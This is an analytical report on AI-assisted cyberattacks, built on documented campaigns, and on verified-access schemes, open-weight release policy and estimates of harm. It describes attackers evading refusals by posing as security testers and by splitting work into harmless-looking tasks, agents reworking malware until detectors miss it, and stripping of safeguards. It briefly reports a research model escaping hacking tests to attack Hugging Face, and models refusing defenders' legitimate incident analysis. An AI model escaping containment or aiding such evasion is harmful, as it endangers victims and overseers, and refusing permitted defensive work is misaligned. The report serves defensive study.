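Most of the help attackers got from the guarded model was with techniques they could find elsewhere. Verizon's analysts counted the existing malicious programs that used each technique and found a median of 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. But existing programs still need someone to choose among them, run them and decide what to do with the results, and an agent can do that.

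### An unskilled attacker and 600 firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign that Amazon observed from 11 January to 18 February 2026. The attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices guard the border between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon thinks the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or very small group with low to medium skill, a financial motive and no known link to a state.

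The person contributed a goal, a basic knowledge of standard hacking tools and the patience to run them. The firewalls' owners had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no second login factor, so the break-ins did not depend on any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

AI models did most of the remaining work. They wrote programs that looked for exposed devices, sorted the stolen settings and showed the results on dashboards, as well as attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. Amazon's investigators would normally have attributed that much custom software to a well-funded team, although it was poorly made and broke in unusual situations. The attacker used models from at least two companies, one as the main assistant and another when a break-in got stuck. Once, the attacker gave a model a complete map of a victim's network,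 with working passwords, and asked how to get further.

The attack failed wherever the victim had done the basics. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because a service was up to date or the port the attack needed was closed. When the plan didn't match the victim's systems, the attacker couldn't fix it, and Amazon saw no sign of the persistence a skilled intruder would have shown. The notes describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected", and the attacker moved on to softer targets.

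This is how Herley's mass attacker behaves, because time spent on a hard target is wasted when hundreds of easy ones are available. The case also supports Lohn's argument for layers of defence, since adding just one layer, a second login factor, would probably have kept the attacker out of most of these firewalls.

Amazon confirmed that the attacker took the full password database of several organisations and targeted their backups, as criminals often do before locking files for ransom. Amazon describes no ransom demand, so the attacker may have earned nothing. Fewer than 600 organisations were affected, because some owned several of the devices.

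Amazon does not mention any AI safeguard in its account. Its investigators found the campaign because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and code on an open server. If one of the AI companies had banned the attacker, the other company's model would still have been available. In the three-way rule, $A$ and $B$ are nearly equal when two models are of similar quality, so neither company alone could have hindered this attacker much, even if the two models together made the whole campaign possible.

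### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a more capable criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and demand money for not publishing it. The attacks affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The operator seems to have worked alone but knew as much about such attacks as a professional crew. They wrote a standing file of instructions with their preferred methods and an order of priority for targets, started from remote-access connections that someone had already compromised, and told the agent when to move on to the next victim.

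Claude Code searched thousands of possible entry points, collected passwords, helped during the break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that cited each organisation's own figures and the regulators that might act against it. Most demands were between 75,000 and 500,000 dollars. For some victims it drew up fallback plans, such as selling the data or blackmailing individual donors.

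Few of the setbacks in Anthropic's account were serious. Security software caught some of the disguised programs at first, and the model suggested other disguises. The operator also gave up on several companies.

Anthropic doesn't report whether any victims paid. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay. If the same share refused here, about five of the 17 paid, and the attacker would have received 375,000 dollars in a month at the lowest demand. This estimate could be too high, because victims who still have their files may be less willing to pay. Buying new accounts and losing a few days would be a trivial loss compared with that sort of income.

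Anthropic banned the attacker's accounts only after the thefts. It also shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier for this type of activity. The attacker hit 17 organisations in a month, about one every two days, so a ban a week earlier would have spared about four.

### The espionage campaign

In the third case, Anthropic detected an operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organizations across technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and got into a handful of them.

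The state-backed group's people chose the targets and built the software that ran the campaign. The software divided an attack into tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, tracked the results and connected the model to ordinary, freely available hacking tools. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the study of banned accounts, called building this software the hardest part.

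After that, people mostly gave approval, deciding when to go from scouting to attacking, which stolen passwords to use and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude took one to four hours to find and test a weakness, and the human part took two to ten minutes. In a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and people for five to 20 minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

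If people do 10 to 20% of the work, each person can cover five to ten times as much. That agrees with Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Neither figure includes the labour of building the software, a fixed cost ($F$) that the group could spread over every later target.

The extortionist and the espionage group both avoided refusals by passing their work off as legitimate security testing. The espionage group also split its work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

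Claude's unreliability slowed the group down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The group had to check every result before acting on it, and each false password it tried gave the victim another chance to notice the attack.

In the study of banned accounts, this group got the maximum score of 100 while using only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group linked techniques, with Claude running one after another and choosing the next. A filter that counts or recognises techniques would therefore have rated the group the same as dozens of medium-risk users.

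Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it went on for so long. The company then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected. By that time the group had stolen data, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. A ban stops attackers from using the model, but it doesn't remove the access they already have to a victim's network.

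### Doubts about the espionage report

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. He also said the attackers' methods were all off-the-shelf. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well.

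Others questioned Anthropic's motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun accused Anthropic of trying to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence. Meta published open models at the time, so he had a stake in the matter too.

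The complaint about verification was fair. The figure of 80 to 90% for AI's share of the work is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. Conventional scanners have long sent thousands of requests automatically, so some of what Anthropic counts as AI work would have been automated anyway. Klein replied that the company had shared the technical traces privately with firms it trusts.

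The doubts about capability have held up less well. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, specialists had found that agents couldn't yet complete multi-step tasks without human input and automated attacks hardly better than decades-old tools. Within months, agents were completing such tasks in tests by RAND and AISI. There was also some independent evidence at the time. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published technical details of a hacking group with suspected links to China and concluded that the group used language models, partly because some of its decisions made no sense.

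Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, which that company can monitor, when it could build something in-house. She suspected that the group wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation may be that Claude Code was better than anything the group could run itself, by enough to justify the risk of exposure. If so, the uplift for at least one state-backed group was substantial in 2025, contrary to what Carlini and colleagues had judged that May.

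China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking. Anthropic's attribution rests partly on evidence it hasn't published, though Klein said the operators kept office hours and were inactive on weekends and a Chinese holiday.

### Agent-run attacks in 2026

Building the control software was the hard part for the espionage group. By the following year, anybody could download free frameworks that did much the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers hacking that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report, which this time included technical traces, found the same way of working among criminals, activists and spies.

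| Operator | Closest tier | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | State-backed group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Between a crew and a state-backed group | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Professional crew | In one breach, data on about 200 customers of a software company |
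| Russian-speaking extortionist | Professional crew | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| French-speaking political activist, working alone | None fits well | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered |

The activist got into a third of the targets, which were websites of political parties and think tanks. The Chinese espionage group had got into a handful of its 30 targets, though those were presumably better defended. The activist used the stolen records to build a search engine that let anybody look up people connected with a political movement. Most people are protected from criminals because attacking them isn't profitable, but that didn't protect these victims from an attacker who wasn't seeking profit.

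The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, rewrote and redeployed it until the products no longer recognised it. Evading a new detection rule used to take an attacker's programmer days. If an agent can do this work, the programmer may need to spend almost no time on it.

The Chinese-speaking group ran agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One agent workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Undergraduates with some training and a good set-up can evidently do things that the typical member of a crime forum can't, which further supports the idea that AI multiplies existing skill as well as replacing it.

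People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and turned it into money. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomous attacks are cheaper, and an operator can run more of them, but they aren't necessarily worse for the victim.

Anthropic says it picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Investigators who start from the victims, such as those at Bitdefender, had found fewer cases, though agents that use ordinary tools may leave few traces an investigator would recognise.

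Verizon's report is the broadest count of actual breaches, but it covers incidents only through October 2025. Verizon reports in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Software flaws were a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon connects the change with AI, which it says has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

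AI may have contributed, but defenders had also become slower. According to jcmunera, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws, down from 38%, and the median repair time rose from 32 to 43 days. If a company repairs a flaw 43 days after it becomes public, an attack that arrives on day 1 instead of day 30 increases its exposure from 13 days to 42. Cutting the attack time from a day to an hour adds less than a day. Slow companies therefore suffer most of the harm from faster exploitation once attackers need only a few days, which even the models of 2025 may have made possible.

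### Bans that come after the break-in

In all three main cases, the attacker had already done some damage before being stopped. If a banned attacker had been adding $v$ victims a day and loses $g$ days before resuming with another account or another company's model, the ban spares about $v \times g$ victims. For the extortionist, $v$ was about 0.57, so a three-day delay would have spared about two organisations. If the extortionist would otherwise have continued at that rate for another six months, a ban that made them give up would have spared about a hundred. Nobody has published how often banned attackers return.

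Bans also have to come faster than they used to. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and another copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in 34 hours. An investigation that takes ten days can't prevent attacks like these. But closing the first suspicious account at once warns the attacker before investigators have identified the other accounts and the victims.

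Bans work even less well against attackers who use stolen access. Companies that build software on an AI model connect to it with an *API key*, a long password for programs. The activist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief pays nothing, and identity checks don't help because the activity appears under a real customer's name. When the AI company closes the key, it interrupts an innocent firm's business, and the attacker switches to another stolen key.

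For these reasons, Anthropic's most capable models now block prohibited hacking requests as they come in, and the company sends borderline work through a verified-access scheme for security professionals. It found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, in the period its September report covers. The blocks may be working, but it is also possible that older models were good enough for what these attackers wanted, or that somebody got through without Anthropic noticing.

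Bans have benefits even when they don't stop the attacker. Anthropic warned organisations that might not otherwise have known about a break-in for months, and a company that knows can change its passwords. Each case also gave Anthropic examples for training its filters to help catch later attackers.

A ban can also expose the attacker. Anthropic worked out that two of the Chinese-speaking operators were undergraduates in Changsha, and that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Exposure might frighten most students, but it would probably deter a Russian intelligence officer less, because the officer has a salary, legal protection at home and colleagues who can open new accounts.

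## Verified access and open-weight models

Security staff testing their employers' networks make many of the same requests as attackers, so a model that blocks hacking requests also hinders security testing. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore loosen the restrictions for customers whose identity and work they have checked.

In the three-way rule, these checks raise $s$, which measures how hard it is to use the best model for an attack. Each better open-weight model raises $B$, the value of doing without the best model. An attacker who fails the check loses only the difference in value between using the best model and doing without it. That difference changes every few months.

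### How the checks work

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Any customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Customers must apply to use Mythos, which is the same underlying model.

Security workers apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which had one tier until October 2026 and now has three. All three include Mythos, and higher tiers relax more of the hacking safeguards.

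| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

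An individual shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation gives its registration number and attests to security measures such as two-factor login. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. A small firm without either needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference.

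Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic normally keeps records of the work to check for misuse. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug hunting under a bug bounty programme's rules, but work for clients needs separate approval.

Some of the rules address stolen API keys, which the French-speaking activist used to run a campaign for a month at other people's expense. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow none. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn keys off.

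OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's programme began, OpenAI restricted its security model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk. In the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, five attempts would get at least one answer from Astra 36% of the time, compared with 93% for Sol. Repeated attempts may also move the account into the higher-risk group, which would make later attempts harder.

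### Whom the checks keep out

A novice could probably pass the check for Defense Access by showing his own passport and falsely claiming an interest in finding software flaws. The process can be quick. AppSec Santa's report describes being blocked one morning and approved by the afternoon. But the novice would have given Anthropic his name, possibly his face, and a record of his requests. The check therefore deters him more by removing his anonymity than by keeping him out, much as the British police adverts deterred booter customers by reminding them of the law.

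Red Team Access excludes more people, including some whom Anthropic would presumably like to help. Independent researchers can't apply, however skilled they are, and a testing firm that opened six months ago may not have the paperwork. Even approved users are sometimes refused help with permitted work.

A well-resourced group can still get in through a front company, a verified customer's stolen account or an employee who will help. A group that plans far enough ahead can also meet a requirement for a year-old registration. Anthropic requires background checks on Red Team users, but those mainly catch people with a record of past misconduct.

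The more verified users a scheme has, the more likely it is that an attacker gains access through one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people have access and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance per year of losing control of their account or helping an attacker. The chance that this happens with at least one of them in a given year is 63%. A scheme large enough to be useful to defenders will probably give an attacker access at some point.

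A leak does less damage if Anthropic notices it quickly. If someone uses a hospital's verified account to attack a foreign ministry, the records won't fit a hospital's work, and Anthropic can withdraw the access. So these routes suit a short operation against a valuable target better than months of attacks on hundreds of firms.

### What the restrictions hold back

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a measure of what these models can do without restrictions. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Unlike a capture-the-flag target,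 Zero Energy had no deliberate way in, so the models had to find one its designers had missed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. All 12 runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and even that would be alarming. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

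The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results show what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards completely, not what they would get from the public versions. A verified customer gets less help than the tested models gave, because some restrictions stay on in every tier.

The task was also easier because no security team was watching the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a company that monitors its systems. The test therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a well-built network without active monitoring no longer keeps out an unrestricted model.

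The price is low for every tier of attacker. A median run with GPT-6.2 Astra costs 168 dollars, so the 1,000 dollars that RAND allows an OC1 operation would pay for nearly six. For an extortionist who demands at least 75,000 dollars from each victim, the price of a run is negligible. Nearly all the difficulty of using such a model is therefore in getting past its safeguards or obtaining a verified account.

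A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a smaller jump between generations on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of these rates at least doubled, whereas results on the institute's network had gone from no successes to complete success. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

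### How far open-weight models trail

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's latest estimate, from July 2026, that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's tests from January to September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months. The 2025 figure comes from internal tests without published results for each model, and the newer evidence on long attacks covers only a handful of simulated networks, so the narrowing is less certain than the two ranges suggest.

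If the gap has stayed the same, the best open-weight models of December 2026 match closed models from May to August. GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by July and failed on Zero Energy every time. So an attacker with an open-weight model probably can't yet break into a network like that one without skilled help, and restricting newer models helps protect companies with good defences. By the same estimate, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in September 2026, would arrive between January and April 2027.

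The restrictions do much less for companies with poor defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software originally built for authorised testing, together with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". According to the FBI, the most prominent of these programs, Artex, had spread to both criminals and state-sponsored groups. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the NCSC thought that basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents were also noisy, so they were easy to detect for anyone looking.

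Running an open-weight model can be cheap too. Commey cites the institute's estimates for a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for the same amount of text, not the same result. But at a seventieth of the price of Claude Opus, an attacker using DeepSeek V4-Pro can afford many more failures if nobody is watching the target.

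The largest open-weight models need expensive equipment. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its Kimi K3, so few criminals could run it at home. The rest would have to rent computing power or pay a company that hosts the model, and a host can ban customers just as Anthropic can.

An attacker can also switch to another company's guarded model, since safeguards varied greatly between companies in July 2026, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

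### Taking the hacking out of an open-weight model

Moonshot tried to limit what attackers would gain from its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Raj's *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?*, it removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practised. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the released model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The predecessor had scored 33%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

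The removal took away 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, about a sixth. It also doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters because any one failure can disrupt an attack with many steps. But anybody who used the predecessor still got a far better hacking tool for free. Much of the skill apparently comes from general programming and reasoning ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

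The method has an advantage over refusals because no prompt can get a downloaded model to supply knowledge it lacks. Someone can train the missing material back in, as Czybik and colleagues trained small models to write better phishing emails, but this takes data, computing power and some skill. The same week, the French company Mistral made the opposite choice and released Large 4, a model designed to help companies find weaknesses in their software. An attacker could also use the model.

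### A model of who is delayed

Commey's paper sets out when it makes sense to withhold a model, dividing potential users into three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, roughly the state-backed groups and stronger crews, will look for a substitute if they can't have the model. *Opportunistic* attackers, who include most novices and some kit users, misuse a model only if it is easy to get. *Defenders* are the many organisations and volunteers who protect software.

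The company can keep the model under its control, give selected defenders a head start before releasing it, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with hardly any. If it keeps control, each group $i$ finds an adequate substitute after a random time that averages $1/\lambda_i$ years. Here $\lambda_S$ is the rate for sophisticated adversaries and $\lambda_D$ the rate for defenders. The chance that a group has a substitute after $t$ years is

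$$1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

With Commey's illustrative rates, $\lambda_S = 0.95$ and $\lambda_D = 0.70$, 61% of sophisticated adversaries would have a substitute for a withheld model after a year, but only 50% of defenders would. Withholding the model would then delay defenders more than the adversaries it targets. Adversaries may be faster because they can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, or *distil* a guarded model (train another model on its answers).

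This doesn't show that the company should release the model. Opportunists have almost no substitute of their own, so a release gives them nearly the whole benefit of the model at once. A head start for defenders also has value, provided that they use it. If $\mu$ is the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place and $\tau$ is the length of the head start in years, they finish before both the adversaries and the public release with probability

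$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

In one of Commey's cases, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, and a one-year head start works only 11% of the time. Verified access also gives defenders a temporary head start, because open-weight models eventually catch up. Its value therefore depends on how quickly verified users fix things.

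Commey compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they change with the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Continued control was best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the ranges and in 7.7% when he narrowed them. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions affect the decision than for choosing a policy.

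### Why removable safeguards can be worth having

Anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, which suggests that adding them is pointless. Commey shows that it may not be. The sophisticated adversaries have the same abilities whether or not the release has safeguards, so they drop out of the comparison. In Commey's linear version of the model, adding safeguards brings a yearly gain of

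$$g = \delta m_O - (b_O - b_G) - \beta f d_O.$$

The total gain in welfare (benefits minus harms, with later years counting for less) is then

$$\frac{g}{\rho} + (I_O - I_G).$$

The values below are Commey's illustrative ones, except for $\beta$, which has no value in his table and is set to 1 here.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter | 0.62 |
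| $m_O$ | Yearly harm from opportunists without safeguards | 0.62 |
| $f$ | Share of defenders' capability that safeguards cost them | 0.13 |
| $d_O$ | Defenders' capability with an open model | 1.50 |
| $\beta$ | Yearly harm that each unit of that capability prevents | 1 |
| $b_G$, $b_O$ | Other yearly benefits with and without safeguards | 0.34, 0.40 |
| $\rho$ | Discount rate, which makes later years count for less | 0.35 |
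| $I_G$, $I_O$ | One-time cost of an irreversible release, with and without safeguards | 0.38, 0.52 |

The safeguards prevent $0.62 \times 0.62 = 0.384$ of misuse a year. They reduce defenders' benefits by $0.13 \times 1.50 = 0.195$ and other benefits by 0.06, which leaves a yearly gain of 0.129. Dividing by 0.35 gives a total of 0.37 over all future years, and the lower one-time cost adds 0.14, for 0.51 overall. The safeguards are worth having even though every skilled attacker ignores them. They would stop being worthwhile if they deterred less than about a third of opportunistic misuse, or if $\beta$ were above 1.9.

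The burden on defenders can be serious. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is slow for a company in the middle of a break-in, so defenders need to apply before they have an emergency or keep an open-weight model ready. (The intruder was mainly an OpenAI research model, which had escaped from internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards.)

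### When one person unlocks the model for everybody

Commey keeps $\delta$ constant and assumes that attackers don't learn from each other. In practice, one skilled person can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and post the altered copy, which unskilled attackers can then download.

Suppose the deterrence halves every six months as the copy spreads, which means it shrinks at a yearly rate of $\theta \approx 1.39$. Its total value is then the yearly amount divided by $\rho + \theta$ instead of $\rho$, or $0.384 / 1.74 = 0.22$ instead of 1.10. If the other terms stay the same, the gain of 0.51 becomes a loss of 0.37. With these values, safeguards produce a net gain only if the deterrence takes more than about 2.3 years to halve.

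Defenders can download the altered copy too, which reduces their burden. If that burden also halved every six months, the total would be slightly positive again, at 0.08. But a hospital's security team will probably hesitate longer than a teenager to run a model altered by a stranger, so the total may well be negative with these numbers.

Altered copies and attack tools seem to spread within months. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and one of that year's criminal chatbots ran on a version without its restrictions. Artex is a closer parallel to an altered model, because its users benefit from work they couldn't have done themselves.

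Sharing altered models probably doesn't remove all of the deterrence, since beginners on the forums got little from unrestricted chatbots, and an impulsive novice may never look for an altered copy. Kit users are more likely to benefit, since they already pay others to solve technical problems, and a seller can run the altered model and rent out access.

A jailbreak of a hosted model spreads just as easily but, judging by the forums, usually stops working within a week. An altered open-weight model works for as long as anybody keeps a copy. Removing dangerous material before training falls somewhere between these two cases. Deleting Kimi's refusals would not restore the knowledge it lacks, so an attacker has to restore that knowledge by further training. Once somebody has done that well, everybody else can download the result.

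## Estimates of harm by attacker tier, from cybercrime to biological weapons

Commey's calculation needed a figure for the yearly harm that unskilled attackers do, and he made one up for illustration. Two research groups have tried to estimate such harm in dollars for each level of attacker, Murray and colleagues in December 2025 and Anterola and colleagues in July 2026. Both multiply Murray and colleagues' four factors, although Anterola and colleagues merge the first two into one:

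$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts each} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attack 20 small firms a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim 50,000 dollars. The expected harm is 20 million dollars a year. AI can raise all four factors. Agents that do the technical work allow more people to attack, and allow each attacker to target more firms. Better lures or exploits raise the chance of success, and a model with access to a victim's accounts can estimate how large a ransom to demand. If each factor rises by half, the harm rises about fivefold, to about 100 million dollars. Errors compound in the same way, so overestimating every factor by half makes the total about five times too high.

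### Nine scenarios and nine human experts

For each of their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated the harm without useful AI, mostly from incident reports a few years old. They then split the attack into steps and asked experts how far each estimate would rise if attackers had a model that could solve a given test problem. The problems came from Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. When a new model solves harder problems, anyone can look up the new estimate without asking the experts again.

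Expert availability limited the study by Murray and colleagues. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one person checked its figures for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans expected total harm to grow far more than Claude did. The human estimates weren't obviously reliable either, since one person's figure for attackers with AI was a third of their figure for attackers without it.

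The method yields a ratio that Murray and colleagues call *efficacy uplift*:

$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{\text{chance of success with AI}}{\text{chance of success without AI}}$$

A rise from 2% to 3% is an efficacy uplift of 1.5. *Volume uplift* is the same ratio for the total number of attacks. With the best models of autumn 2025, efficacy rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Volume rose most in phishing and in data theft with bought passwords, both near the bottom of the scale. Total harm also rose in seven scenarios, most of all in phishing.

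Apart from phishing, Murray and colleagues found no strong link between an attacker's level and the uplift from AI. This is only weak evidence that AI helps all levels equally, because with nine scenarios a correlation has to reach about 0.67 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The type of attack also changes with the attacker's level, so the effects of level and attack type are hard to separate.

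In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, harm fell when attackers got AI. Murray and colleagues suspect that the way Claude expressed its uncertainty was partly responsible. They turn an estimate of a quantity into an average using the lowest plausible value $a$, the likeliest value $m$ and the highest plausible value $b$:

$$\text{average} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

For example, the historical record might suggest that 2 attacks a year is most likely, with a range of 1 to 30 and an average of 6.5. If Claude raises the most likely number to 3 but narrows the range to 2 to 6, the average falls to 3.3. The estimated harm roughly halves, even though the most likely number of attacks went up. Claude also reasoned that AI tools would mislead and hinder skilled spies. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught did lose time that way, but AI still did most of the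 group's work.

### Dividing up 500 billion dollars

Anterola and colleagues instead start with a global total. They take an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% interval from 100 billion to a trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack in their classes AT1 to AT5. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would bring and how often those would succeed. They consider a model as capable as Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and at first assume that anyone can use it.

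For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. If 60% of the extra 5,000 succeed and each causes 4 million dollars in harm, AI adds 12 billion dollars in harm a year. The table totals the ten kinds by class, in billions of dollars a year. Its last column shows how much harm would remain, under their assumptions, if only verified users had the model.

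| Class | Typical attacks | Harm without AI | AI adds, public access | AI adds, verified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Mass phishing, simple malware | 120 | 26.40 | 0.03 |
| AT2 | Payment fraud by email, ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.25 | 0.12 |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 150 | 18.00 | 0.16 |
| AT4 | Unknown flaws in well-defended targets, attacks through software suppliers | 60 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
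| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 30 | 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| Total | | 500 | 67.90 | 0.32 |

With public access, the two lowest classes account for 49.65 billion dollars, or 73% of the total. Anterola and colleagues call this dominance a modelling choice, not a finding, because they chose the ten baseline figures to add up to 500 billion.

Only two inputs have much measurement behind them. Researchers estimated the 500 billion figure from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. The 60% comes from the AI Security Institute's simulated network, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten runs. The paper's other inputs are guesses, including the extra volume, the success rates in the other classes and the effect of each kind of access.

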